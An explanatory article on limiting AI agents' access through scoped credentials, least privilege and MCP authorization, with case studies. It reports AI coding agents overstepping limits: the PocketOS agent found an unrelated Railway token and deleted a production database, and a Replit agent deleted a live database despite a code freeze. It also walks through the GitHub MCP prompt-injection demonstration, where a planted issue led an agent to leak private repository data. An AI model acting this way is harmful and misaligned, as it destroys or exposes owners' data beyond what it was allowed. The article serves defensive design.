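# Limiting AI agents' access to external services and telephones through scoped credentials

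## What credentials, scopes and reachable services are

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. The model only produces text, so it needs an outside service to send an email, delete a database record, charge a card or place a phone call. Most such services accept a request only if it includes a credential, which is a secret or signed object such as an API key, an access token or a card number. Whoever deploys an agent can therefore limit it by limiting its credentials, and this limit does not depend on the model behaving well.

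A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources that it allows. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource. A scoped credential is deliberately limited by operation, resource, time, amount or recipient, such as a card with a $200 limit or a key that gives read access to one folder and expires at midnight. An agent's reachable services are all the services it can use, including public ones, such as an open web form, that require no credential.

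### The path of one request

Many AI assistants asked to email a colleague would do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, a growing share of which act on the world.

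The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) names three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is the component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server.

1. The client asks each server for its tools. For each tool the server returns a name, a description and the inputs it expects, and the host makes the combined list available to the model.
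2. The model reads the owner's request and proposes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments: recipient, subject, text. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
3. The host intercepts the proposed call and routes it to the right server. Ordinary software can refuse the call here. If the server is remote and requires authorization, the client attaches an access token for it.
4. The tool server checks that token and then makes a separate request to the mail service, with a credential that the mail service recognises.
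5. The mail service checks that this credential is genuine and that its scope covers sending. If so, it sends the message; otherwise it returns an error.
6. The result travels back to the model, which reads it and picks its next action.

The tool server's own request to the mail service is the least settled part. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that MCP had not fully standardised how a server proves its identity to the service behind it, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids the server from simply forwarding whatever token the client sent, partly because the service could then mistake who is calling.

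The mail service receives a credential and a request but not the conversation, so it cannot check whether the owner wanted this particular message. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether that party may take the requested action. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor that chose the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different.

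A credential broker holds the real credential and makes approved requests for the agent, so the agent never sees the credential. Without a broker, an agent that can read a key may be able to use it directly, outside the tool that the key belongs to.

### Keys, tokens and consent

An API key, the simplest credential, is a string that a service gives an account holder, whose programs include it in every request. Usually anyone who has the string can use it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock observes that accounts for automated software often have long-lived keys and broad scopes, and that their owners seldom replace the keys.

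OAuth lets users grant an application access without sharing their own credentials (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). Many users know it from the screens that ask whether an app may see their contacts. The application sends the user to an authorization server, which shows what access the application wants. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token for those scopes and a set period, and the application attaches the token to each request. Some applications also receive a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens after the old ones expire.

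The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses a draft of OAuth 2.1, the newest version of OAuth. Its *Authorization* (2026) gives the example of a client that tries to write a file with a token that lacks the scope "files:write". The server refuses with the error "insufficient_scope" and identifies the missing scope. The client may then request a wider token, a procedure known as step-up authorization. It requests its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. Over a long task, a token can therefore grow until it covers everything that any step required.

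A tool can use MCP without being well limited. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and servers that run on the user's own machine through MCP's local connection take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings stored on that machine. How narrow those credentials are depends on whoever put them there.

Telephone access also depends on credentials. Software can buy phone numbers, place and receive calls, and send texts through a telephony API, which it typically reaches with a key. But the person who answers a call has no scope to check and must judge the caller by what they hear. Many services also treat a phone number as proof of identity and confirm a customer by texting a code to it, so an agent with a phone line may be able to obtain further credentials.

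### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can act for a user or under its own identity. With delegated access, the user consents and the token allows some of what that user could do. An agent with its own identity has a separate account, permissions and log entries, much like a new employee. South warns against impersonation, a common practice in which an agent uses a user's login and the service cannot tell the two apart. South instead recommends delegation in which the agent proves what the user allowed and remains identifiable as an agent.

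According to Microsoft's security guidance, teams often fail to decide whether an agent uses a person's delegated access or its own account, and they notice this only during an incident, when logs may show which tool ran but not who authorized it or under what role. The choice also changes what can go wrong. Delegated access limits the agent to one user's rights, which may be very broad. An agent with its own account may have rights that the people making requests lack.

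The second situation has long been known in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked the request and correctly found that the compiler had permission to write there.

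Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Checking file names would not have helped much, since some users had good reason to write to that directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a single object that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the user's output.

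Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that the agent treats as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues class it as a variant of the confused deputy problem. The writer of the text has no authority over the user's accounts but can use the user's authority through the agent.

### Enforced limits and instructions

The usual answer to all of this is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their wording, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason they gave is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle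 is useful even without an attacker.

An agent can be restricted by instructions or by enforced limits. An instruction is a restriction stated in text to the model, such as "never touch the production database", and it works only if the model follows it. An enforced limit is applied by software outside the model, and the model's choices cannot change it. Silverlock writes that "The prompt is not a perimeter" and argues that limits belong in the software that handles tool calls and in the network. A model can misjudge an instruction, and injected text can persuade it to ignore one.

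Agents still need instructions, because scopes do not cover every rule. A mail scope may separate reading from sending, but it is unlikely to express "do not mention my medical appointments". Where the service has no scope for a rule, the deployer must either add a check in the host or tool server or rely on the model to follow the instruction. Relying on the model is reasonable for matters of tone but a poor choice for anything irreversible.

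An enforced limit can be an allow list, which names the only things permitted, or a deny list, which names the only things forbidden. If something is left off an allow list, the agent cannot do it and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a deny list may go unnoticed until the agent takes the forgotten action. Silverlock therefore favors refusing tool calls and network destinations by default. Ibrahim and Li object that agents can trigger too many kinds of action for anyone to list, and would rather limit the resources an agent may touch. The two positions overlap, since a list of permitted folders is also an allow list, but limiting resources alone does not restrict what the agent does inside a folder.

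### Four sets of actions

To see where a limit fell short, it helps to compare what the task needs, what the owner believes she granted, what the credential allows, and the agent's effective authority. Effective authority is everything the agent can cause through the credentials and tools within its reach, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

Suppose Dana wants an assistant to check her work calendar every Friday and email her colleague Lee the hours when she is free. She connects it to her Google account and approves two scopes. Google describes the first as "Send email on your behalf", without mentioning recipients. The second gives read-only access to calendars. Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a reference page for programmers, defines it as covering any calendar the user can access. For Dana, that includes calendars her manager and family have shared with her.

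| Set | Members in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| What the task needs | Read next week's events in Dana's work calendar; send Lee one message a week |
| What Dana believes she granted | Read her work calendar; email her colleagues about scheduling |
| What the credential allows | Read and download every calendar Dana can open; send any text to any address in her name |
| What the agent can cause by any route | All of the above; tell a stranger when her family is away; have a travel agent book a flight on the strength of an email from Dana; submit public web forms, if the assistant also has a browser |

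Dana believes she allowed the assistant to email all her colleagues, but the task only requires emailing Lee. The difference between what she believes she allowed and what the task needs is ordinary over-granting. The extra access causes no trouble by itself, but it adds to the possible damage if the assistant makes a mistake or a stranger's calendar invitation contains an injected instruction.

The gap between belief and credential produces surprises. Dana thinks "read-only calendar" means her own, and she has no reason to check. Nobody need have been careless for such a gap to open. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the case of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly, and a message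 to Bob goes through. They state the missing requirement as a set inclusion:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the policy the user approved, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, ℰ gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The controls allow mail to Bob, which the policy doesn't permit, so the inclusion fails even though the credential is valid.

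An agent's effective authority can exceed what its credentials were meant to allow, even when every check passes, or because no check exists. An agent that can read a calendar and send email can send a family's holiday dates to a stranger, though each permission is harmless enough alone. Microsoft describes the same effect in an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the combination permits actions that no one authorized as a whole. Other effects depend on people, such as the travel agent who trusts Dana's address. Public services need no credential, so narrowing the token does not limit an agent's access to them. South adds that agents which operate a browser or a screen directly bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces.

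A credential can also allow less than the task needs. The service then refuses the agent's request. What happens next may be worse, because someone widens the access in a hurry or the agent looks for another route. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad reading role, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants more access than the fix requires.

The confused deputy problem fits none of these gaps. If a stranger persuades the assistant to send him Dana's free hours, Dana may have approved every operation involved, but the assistant is acting for the stranger. The comparison reveals this only if each entry identifies whom the agent is acting for.

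### Why agents strain access control built for people and programs

Fixed programs often hold far more permission than they use, with little harm. Cronofy, a calendar-scheduling service, explains that it must request Google's full calendar scope to create calendars, and that this scope also allows deleting them. Cronofy has no code that deletes calendars, so that permission goes unused. An agent that can reach the token and write its own requests could use it. If a tool server holds the token and offers no deletion tool, the agent is limited in roughly the same way as Cronofy, which is why the choice of tools counts as an enforced limit.

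Limiting an agent's permissions to what a task needs is difficult because the agent's plan is incomplete when someone grants it authority. Software can record the intention of a person who clicks "delete", but a person who asks an agent for a report states only a goal, and the agent works out the operations as it reads. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for such a report. One processes approved records on the user's own machine, and the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Both might produce a good report, and the second plan might need all of its permissions. An administrator who trims permissions to fit the second plan would appear to satisfy least privilege but still grant more access than the task needs.

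Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that a plan π requires and G is the set already granted, the agent should first look for a good enough plan that satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none. But the agent may need access to inspect some resources before it can compare plans, so they suggest authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any expansion of access as a separate request.

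The agent's plan also changes as it reads, and some of those changes are legitimate. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, the user has already approved Alice as a recipient, and a trusted directory supplies her address, while a retrieved document asks the agent to copy in Bob. Using Alice's address stays within what the user granted, but adding Bob would extend the grant, which the document's author has no authority to do. The model receives both the address and the request as text, and nothing in an OAuth token distinguishes them. Ibrahim and Li note the related problem that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it, while the agent can come up with actions that no scope listed.

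Controls designed for people also assume a slower pace. Silverlock observes that organisations often review employees' permissions every quarter, whereas an agent's task may last minutes. Silverlock also notes that an agent with a database connection and an open network path can copy out a table before alarms tuned to human activity react. Asking a person to approve each step does not solve this problem. South expects users to face thousands of such requests and approve them by reflex, but also finds that granting a flexible agent its permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege.

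Designers disagree about what to do when an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more access. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, regards step-up authorization as an important tool for long tasks, which may require additional privileges as new information appears. Silverlock would cap permissions when the task starts and only let them shrink after that, so broader access would require a newly authorized task. A cap blocks some legitimate work that nobody foresaw. Step-up authorization lets that work continue, but where it relies on a user's consent, the decision falls to someone who may already have approved forty requests that day.

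## PocketOS: a token that could delete more than its user knew

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the AI code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live production database, which held its customers' bookings. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, the database's cloud host, using a valid token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses.

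PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about what Railway's tokens and backups allowed, and about whose job it was to prevent the deletion.

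### The deletion

Crane gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. A credential mismatch got in its way.
2. The agent looked for a Railway API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. It sent Railway's API the command "volumeDelete" with the ID of one volume, a virtual disk on which a database keeps its files.
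4. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held production data, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, as Abdelwahab acknowledges.

Crane then asked the agent for an explanation, and he and many news outlets called its reply a confession. It included the line "I violated every principle I was given". A language model generates such a reply from the conversation so far, as it does any other text, and by then the conversation included the deletion and a request to explain it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic. In the reply, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the reply is not evidence of it, or of any motive. Futurism rightly warns that Crane's account relies on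 this self-diagnosis. Railway has separately confirmed the found token, the command and the deleted production volume, which are the facts that matter most here.

### How much data came back

Reports of the recovery conflict because there were two recoveries. On Saturday PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which lacked every booking and new customer since. Renters were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote his long post at this point, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

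The second recovery came on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows Crane's announcement dated Monday, probably because of time zones. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirms the recovery in his announcement but does not say how complete it was or mention any remaining gap.

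So PocketOS probably got everything back about two days after the deletion. Some later articles missed this, including Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, which still described the three-month-old backup as the final outcome on 4 May. According to the same article, Railway attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the ticket.

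### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool, and he believed it allowed only that. He says he had no idea it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it had he known. The token allowed every action he could take anywhere in his Railway account. The agent could take all of those actions too, because it could read the file containing the token and send requests over the network.

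Crane also claims, too strongly, that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, and Railway had documented project tokens by November 2025. The table uses the current descriptions in Railway's *Public API* and in a guide for agents that Railway had published by August 2026.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can do, in every workspace | Yes; the agent found one of these |
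| Workspace token | Every project in one team's workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | No, if the volume belonged only to production |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Probably; the documentation mentions no limit on deleting |
| OAuth access | Projects or workspaces the user picks, at viewer, member or admin level | Depends on the project and level |

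Crane was right that Railway did not limit its API tokens by operation, so he could not have made one that only managed domains. If the domains belonged to the production service, as customers' web addresses normally do, the narrowest token for the job was a project token for production. That token would have protected the rest of his account but might not have protected this volume. Other services, such as GitHub, offer tokens limited by operation.

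Months later, in August 2026, the forum user dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway still had none. It pointed to Railway's MCP server and suggested telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS already had instructions for its agent, and they had not prevented the deletion.

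### Where the token was

A coding agent that can run commands on a developer's computer can usually read every file the developer can. Any credential in those files adds to what the agent can do, even if the credential was meant for another project. A developer who thinks a token is minor has little reason to hide it, so the mistake about this token's scope probably led to the mistake of storing it where the agent could read it.

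PocketOS could have run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment with only the files for its task, or kept the token in a password store that the agent could not open. Short-lived credentials and brokers also reduce the risk because they leave little on disk that stays useful for long. A network allow list that omitted Railway's API would have blocked the request even after the agent had found the token.

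Railway already offered a remote MCP server, announced a week before the deletion, that needed no stored token. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share. Abdelwahab argues that an agent cannot go rogue through this server because it offers only predefined tools. Even if those tools are safe, an agent that also has a terminal can bypass the server and call the API with any token it finds.

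### Staging, production and confirmation

Railway lets customers separate staging from production, which Abdelwahab describes as a way to keep actions in one environment from affecting the other. This separation did not protect PocketOS, because the token was valid in both environments and the command specified a volume but no environment. Crane's account does not make clear whether both environments shared the volume or the agent had the wrong ID. If the volume was shared, even a token limited to staging might have reached production data.

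Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or getting approval by text message or email. As a reader at The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out, typing a name would not have stopped this agent, because it could have put the name in its next request. Approval by email has the same weakness if the agent can read the inbox.

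Another reader there describes a better version from Amazon's cloud service. Once the owner turns on deletion protection for a database, deleting it takes two requests, one to remove the protection and one to delete the database. This works if only a few privileged accounts may remove the protection, but with a token like Crane's, the agent could make both requests.

Railway's dashboard has this kind of confirmation step for its own built-in agent, which proposes changes and waits for the user to apply them. In May 2026 a customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that this agent had erased a database (danniel-porto, 2026). Railway's automated reply pointed to screenshots showing that the customer had discarded the changes, so the deletion never happened. However, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that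 the built-in agent had deleted a disk and left an empty one in its place.

### Why the undo did not work

Railway's dashboard also had a soft delete. When someone deletes a volume there, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it, and the owner can cancel the deletion during that time.

The dashboard and outside programs use the same API, but the API had more than one way to delete a volume, and Railway had attached the undo to one of them instead of to the volume itself. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, explains that dashboard deletions went through a path with a grace period, whereas the agent had called an operation without one. Abdelwahab calls that operation a legacy endpoint and notes that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API carrying out commands immediately.

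Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. An agent with a broad token can still take a business offline, but the owner can restore it during that time, and nobody has to predict which token the agent will find. Crane was alerting Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would probably have spared his customers the weekend's disruption. It would not help an owner who notices after three days, and it doesn't stop an agent from corrupting records or sending them to a stranger.

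The new delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping its contents. muckenhammer-create (2026) was told this in a reply to *Production Data Loss*, a request for help posted in May after replacing a volume.

### Backups that shared the volume's fate

Crane also complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and tlonny had raised the danger on the company's forum before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

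Abdelwahab gives a different account. He writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway did recover the data, so usable copies must have survived somewhere, but PocketOS could not see or restore them, so for two days they were of no use to it.

Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well. In May it added point-in-time recovery, which continuously copies a database's change log to separate storage so the owner can restore the database to a chosen moment. But according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, only copies that customers export themselves survive the deletion of a volume or project. Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning about wiping. An exported copy is safest stored with another provider, under a credential that the agent cannot read, because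 an account token gives access to everything in the Railway account.

### Who was responsible

Crane blames Railway most. His best argument is that customers cannot guard against permissions that nobody told them a token had. He also faults Cursor, which advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. The deletion happened even though he was using a flagship model with explicit safety rules. He concludes that such rules are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system.

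Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic, but the facts offer them some defense. The agent could not have deleted anything without a token that PocketOS had left within its reach and to which Railway had given such broad powers. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards also forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. This is a weak excuse, since the rule's intent was plain, but it shows how easily a written rule can fail to cover the case that matters.

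Railway's best argument is that its API handled a properly authenticated request as it should, and that narrower tokens were available. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but nobody granted the agent that token. Abdelwahab is more candid, conceding that Railway's token page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

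Many readers at The Daily WTF blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful token in a readable file and keeping no recent backup elsewhere. The criticism of the backups is hard to rebut, because the documentation stated the risk and a copy stored elsewhere would have survived whatever the token allowed. Railway still bears the largest share of the blame, because it could remove immediate deletion for every customer with one change, as it did within days, while each customer would have had to discover the danger alone.

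### Similar deletions

Such accidents still happen with newer models. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Chandler describes an earlier case in which a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site run by the developer Alexey Grigorev. Amazon restored the database within a day. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but none of his preventive measures changed the agent.

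The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a company that lets people build and host programs in a browser. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that Lemkin said the agent had deleted a live database, and that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable". Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which kept the same access to the database. To enforce it, Replit would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to change the database until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

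## GitHub: one token for every repository

GitHub stores code in public and private repositories. Its MCP server lets a coding assistant work in them with the user's token. A developer who knows exactly what the token allows can still be harmed, because the agent can combine permitted actions in ways nobody intended.

One such credential is the classic personal access token, a key that users generate and assign scopes to. The "repo" scope covers work on repositories. GitHub's instructions for its MCP server (2026) list it under the advice to grant only minimum scopes, though it gives broad access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares that access with the access needed for the modest task of summarising one repository's open issues. An issue is a bug report or request, and anyone on GitHub can file one in a public repository.

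| | Needed for the summary | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | About 40 |
| Tools that can write | 0 | 16 |
| Repositories | 1 | Every repository the user can access, including private ones |

The token also permits actions beyond those of the tools the server loads. By default, the server leaves out the tools for GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated builds and tests. According to the same instructions, the tools for reading a build's log and starting a build both require the repo scope. An agent that obtained the token could therefore start builds even if the server hasn't loaded those tools, and a user can't use this scope to let the agent read logs without also letting it start builds.

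Users can limit the tools that the server offers. A read-only setting removes every tool that can write, even one listed by name in the configuration. Users can also load individual tools. GitHub (2025) explains that before its hosted server had this option, someone who wanted only to read files and pull requests had to load two sets containing 27 tools. These limits are enforced as long as the agent can use the token only through the server, but they don't restrict which repositories the agent can reach.

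### The 2025 demonstration

In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed how the extra access could be exploited. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository and several private ones. The researchers filed an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could have, and put instructions for an agent in its text. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

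The agent made three kinds of request, and the owner had the right to make all of them:

1. It read the public issues. The owner had asked for this, and anyone may read them.
2. It read the private repositories. The owner may read them, and the agent could too because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works on the user's account.
3. It opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Coding assistants do this routinely.

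The pull request contained the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America, and anyone could read it. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The harm occurred when the agent carried text from the second step to the third. GitHub could check whether the token allowed each request, but it could not determine from the last request that the text came from a private repository. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. The repo scope allows reading and writing, and offers no way to forbid the agent to copy what it reads in one place into another.

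Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The agent had become a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of whoever wrote the issue.

The company proposes a rule in its own product, Guardrails, that blocks an agent from using more than one repository in a session. The rule would have stopped the test agent at its second step. It would also stop a developer who wants to compare two repositories, and it cannot catch a leak through a tool whose calls Guardrails does not monitor.

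### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called the combination "the lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his comment on the demonstration. A fuller essay published three weeks later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), lists the three parts as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

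An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. The attacker hides instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent may follow them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because an agent that can only load images from the web can still put stolen text in an image's address.

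Each part of the GitHub attack has a matching control. A token without access to private repositories keeps the agent from reading private data. The server's read-only setting prevents it from opening a pull request, although it may have another way to send data out, such as a browser. For untrusted content, GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* describes a "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which limits content from users who lack permission to change the code. Lockdown mode doesn't change the owner's access, and a trusted colleague could still paste in a stranger's text.

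Filtering out malicious text, which seems less restrictive, has a poor record. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes how 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The trifecta is a poor general safety test because it covers only data theft. Instructions in an issue could lead an agent to add a hidden weakness to public code, putting everyone who installs the program at risk. The agent needs no private data to do this, so the trifecta's three conditions are not all met. The PocketOS deletion also falls outside the trifecta, since nobody stole anything. Willison acknowledges this gap in the later post and welcomes a rule from Meta that partly addresses it.

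### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised through a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. Its designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, give it no sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

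The rule covers sabotage as well as theft because it includes changes of state alongside outward communication. It would have flagged the GitHub agent, which had all three properties. Other agents can pass the rule and still do a great deal of damage.

The PocketOS agent is one of them. It could reach and change a production system, which gives it B and C, and nobody has reported that it read any malicious text. Meta describes an acceptable "High-Velocity Internal Coder" that changes production systems with little human intervention, as long as filters keep untrusted data away from it. Such filters would not have protected the PocketOS database. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that least privilege is still necessary.

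Another of Meta's examples, a research assistant, has properties A and C. It browses the web, fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses, using a browser with no saved logins and little private information. A malicious page could steal little from this agent but could still make it submit forms on other people's websites. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records that the diagram first published with the rule labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in a forum thread about the rule, objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm without any private data, and added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

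The rule can also block legitimate work. A developer might ask an assistant to read a public bug report, find the solution in a private repository and publish it in the public one. This task requires all three properties. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, whose own design includes the Rule of Two, accept that moving private code to a public repository would need either an exception from the owner or a trusted step that cleans the material before a separate session publishes it. Starting a new session does not help if it has to read the same content again.

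Meta's definition does not settle whether a public repository counts as a sensitive system. The code is not secret, but thousands of programs may rely on it. Reading strangers' bug reports and changing the code is ordinary work for a coding assistant. If the repository counts as sensitive, an assistant doing this work has all three properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, it has only two and may work alone.

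### What a fine-grained token would have stopped

GitHub also offers fine-grained personal access tokens, which the owner can restrict to chosen repositories and specific permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa conclude that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. GitHub would have refused both the request for private files and the pull request, and either refusal would have been enough. The issue could still have distorted the summary.

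The difficulty comes with the next request. In Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's example, the user then wants a failing build fixed, which requires changing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The table shows such a sequence, ending with the private-to-public case.

| Task | Access needed | What a malicious issue could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the public repository's issues | Read its issues | A misleading summary |
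| Fix its failing build | Read and change its code | Harmful code in the public repository |
| Move a feature there from a private repository | Read the private code as well | Publication of that private code |

A single token for all these tasks must grant every permission that any of them needs. If the token's standing grant is G and task i requires the set of permissions Aᵢ, then during task i the agent also holds G \ Aᵢ, the permissions that the task doesn't use. When a new kind of task adds permissions to G, the agent holds them during all the other tasks too. A user who keeps widening a fine-grained token whenever the agent gets stuck will end up with one almost as broad as the classic token.

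The alternative is to make many tokens. GitHub recommends a separate one for each project, which limits the repositories each token can reach but gives an agent the same permissions for summarising a project as for coding in it. Invariant Labs says token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would give an agent extra permissions for minutes at a time. Both points are fair, but neither justifies keeping the classic token for a job as narrow as the summary.

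The server checks a classic token's scopes and hides the tools they do not cover, as GitHub (2026) announced in January. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub refuses the calls that the token does not allow. Both kinds of token limit what the agent can do, but an agent with the safer, fine-grained token may propose many actions that fail. Failure can prompt an agent to look for a stronger credential, as the PocketOS agent did when its first one did not work.

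### How common excess privilege is

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. That finding concerns permissions that people left in place, while the other measurement they cite concerns choices that AI models made.

The workflow figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which covers 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script, not an AI agent, and runs on GitHub Actions. The researchers found the repositories through records of automated activity between 2019 and July 2021. At that time GitHub gave each workflow permission to change its repository unless the developer declared other permissions, and only 900 workflows declared any. Of these, 62% were limited to read access.

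The 99.8% thus matches the share of workflows whose developers had left the default unchanged. Koishybayev and colleagues counted write access as excessive because they reasoned that build systems should almost never write to the code repository. They did not measure which permissions each workflow used. Their method also favoured repositories where a workflow had already done something visible, so some of these workflows probably needed write access. The figure is good evidence that developers rarely change a permissive default, but weaker evidence of how much access was unnecessary.

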